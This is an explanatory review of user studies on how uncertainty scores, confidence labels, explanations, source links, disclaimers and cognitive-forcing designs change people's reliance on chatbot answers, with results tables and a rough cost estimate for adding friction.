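Developers can also show uncertainty as a number or a colour. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, a third saw uncertain words on a red background, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

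| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI by about six points whether it was right or wrong, so people agreed more often without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The single score may have made them worse at this, but the differences in how well people told the answers apart could be due to chance. None of the displays clearly changed how many questions people got right.

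Showing people a score for each step made them check less. They searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no scores, and they also clicked fewer links. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. Yet the people who saw step scores were also the least confident in their own answers.

The uncertainty scores came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept them even when the model was confident and wrong. Better scores might have helped more, so the experiment doesn't show that displaying uncertainty can never help.

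Better calibration may not be enough to change people's trust or decisions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with models simpler than chatbots, which predicted rain or whether a borrower would repay a loan. Calibrating the rain model cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people did not trust the calibrated models more, and their decisions did not follow the predictions any more closely.

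Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the numbers for how people perceive probabilities. They used prospect theory, an account of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, on which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If *p* is the probability shown, the perceived probability is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% feels like about 17%. They therefore showed people more extreme numbers, such as 90% when the calibrated probability was 79%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed these predictions more closely than the calibrated ones, but their trust ratings still did not change.

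This looks like an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution, because people responded more to differences between predictions. However, people can follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. The displayed numbers are also false if taken at face value, so someone who knows how to read probabilities would be overconfident after seeing 90%.

### How people read a warning

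People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean how much of the answer was right, or how much of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought a confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

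That user took high confidence to mean that a speaker was vouching for the answer, whereas someone who reads it as a probability is closer to treating the chatbot as an instrument. The same label could therefore lead one user to skip checking and help another decide how much to check.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with different confidence labels, with sources or with neither. The labels and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. It is reassuring that the labels' influence didn't last, but users often have to act before they learn whether an answer is right.

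Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Most said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few described the AI as something like an instrument, with a certainty score that triggers a message when the score falls too low. Another participant suggested that the AI didn't want to risk being wrong and ruining its credibility. That explanation assumes the AI has something to lose by being wrong, which Butlin and Viebahn think is not true of current chatbots.

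First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to depend on the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but did not change how human-like it seemed. With first-person hedges, 21% of people blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7% with impersonal hedges. Impersonal hedges more often led people to blame the evidence or the difficulty of the question.

There is some evidence that warnings lower trust, but little that they change whether people take a chatbot as a speaker or as an instrument. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes fits either stance, since speakers and instruments can both be wrong. To test a notice about stance, researchers could tell one group that nobody vouches for the answers and another that the answers come from a knowledgeable assistant, then give both groups answers with the same error rate.

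### Explanations and sources

Explanations are supposed to give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether they do, and whether links to sources work better. 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers varied whether the AI answered correctly and whether it gave an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

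| Response included | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

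Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. People also spent longer on the questions, especially those the AI got wrong, where the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

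But sources made people more confident even when the AI was wrong. In those cases, their confidence in their final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 32% of these answers were right. So people can get better at choosing answers and still misjudge how often they are right.

People opened at least one link in only about 28% of the responses that gave both an answer and sources. Links can influence people who never open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but had clicked a link for only about a third. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

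Reading a source's title is a poor way to check an answer that the page does not support. The sources in the 2025 experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them had a good chance of finding the error. Biswas and Lin cite earlier work in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer weak support, and Warren and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent sources. In those cases, links may raise agreement with wrong answers too.

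### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, some people had to click a button, some had to give their own answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

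When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the cognitive forcing groups. Of those shown the suggestion right away, 8% found the right ingredient anyway, compared with 27% in the cognitive forcing groups and 49% of people working without AI.

Yet the forcing groups did hardly any better overall, picking the right ingredient 57% of the time compared with 56%. They must have lost some right answers when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions still grew, from about 8 points to 19, so they did become more discerning. But the AI was right often enough that the small loss on those questions cancelled most of the gain on the ones it got wrong.

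People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. Among other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Cognitive forcing may therefore help least with the people most likely to accept advice without thinking.

### Interventions compared

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three changes to an AI's advice in the same experiment. One added a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another highlighted uncertain words. The third, a form of cognitive forcing, left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the AI's reasoning. About 100 people saw each kind of advice, and another 100 saw ordinary advice.

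Each participant answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and advice that would not. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway to the AI's number.

| Advice | Law questions: good advice | Law questions: bad advice | Jars: good advice | Jars: bad advice |
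|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the law questions, the disclaimer widened the gap from 10 to 27 points. Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice, good or bad. Leaving out the answer seemed to help on the law questions, but on the jars it made people as likely to follow bad advice as good.

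The disclaimer's success is weak evidence that it helps people tell good advice from bad. The researchers measured discernment by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. They compared this ratio with the ratio for ordinary advice 12 times, across interventions, tasks and definitions of following. Only the disclaimer's success was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and at least one such result could easily occur by chance in 12 comparisons. It also rests on only two questions, and the same disclaimer had no clear effect in the jar task.

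Participants also gave their own answers before seeing any advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. So a disclaimer may work differently for someone who reads the chatbot's answer first.

Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. Raees and Papangelis sorted the factors in the studies they reviewed by their effect on appropriate reliance.

| Effect | Factors |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, explanations that set out a deduction, second opinions, cognitive effort |
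| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations using examples or important features, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The pattern slightly favours making people think over giving them more information. But each entry rests on only one to three studies, and some of the negative factors, such as difficult tasks, are not design features meant to help users. "No effect" can also hide two opposite changes, as in the earlier study of explanation styles, where examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR.

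### When friction is worth its cost

In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, the disclaimer added little time, but leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on advice about the jars, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as less helpful with the interventions, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

Warnings that are easy to add may lose their effect with repetition. Bo, Wan and Anderson point out that people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Each of their participants saw only four pieces of advice, whereas a chatbot user may see the same disclaimer thousands of times.

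Friction takes more time per error avoided as chatbots become more accurate. Suppose a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers, and a 30-second wait lowers the share of wrong answers people follow by 16 points, as cognitive forcing did on average in the meal experiment. Over 1,000 answers, people would follow eight fewer wrong ones and spend 500 minutes waiting, or about an hour for each error avoided. They would probably also reject some right answers. This could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not film times. It therefore makes sense to add friction only where errors would do serious harm or there is good reason to doubt the model's answer.

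People already weigh effort against stakes to some extent. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer matters to them, such as when writing an email to their boss.

The kind of friction also matters. A 30-second pause helps people who can work out the answer in that time, as they often can with the carbohydrates in a meal. The person with the headache cannot work out a maximum dose by thinking harder, so a prompt to read the packet would help them more.
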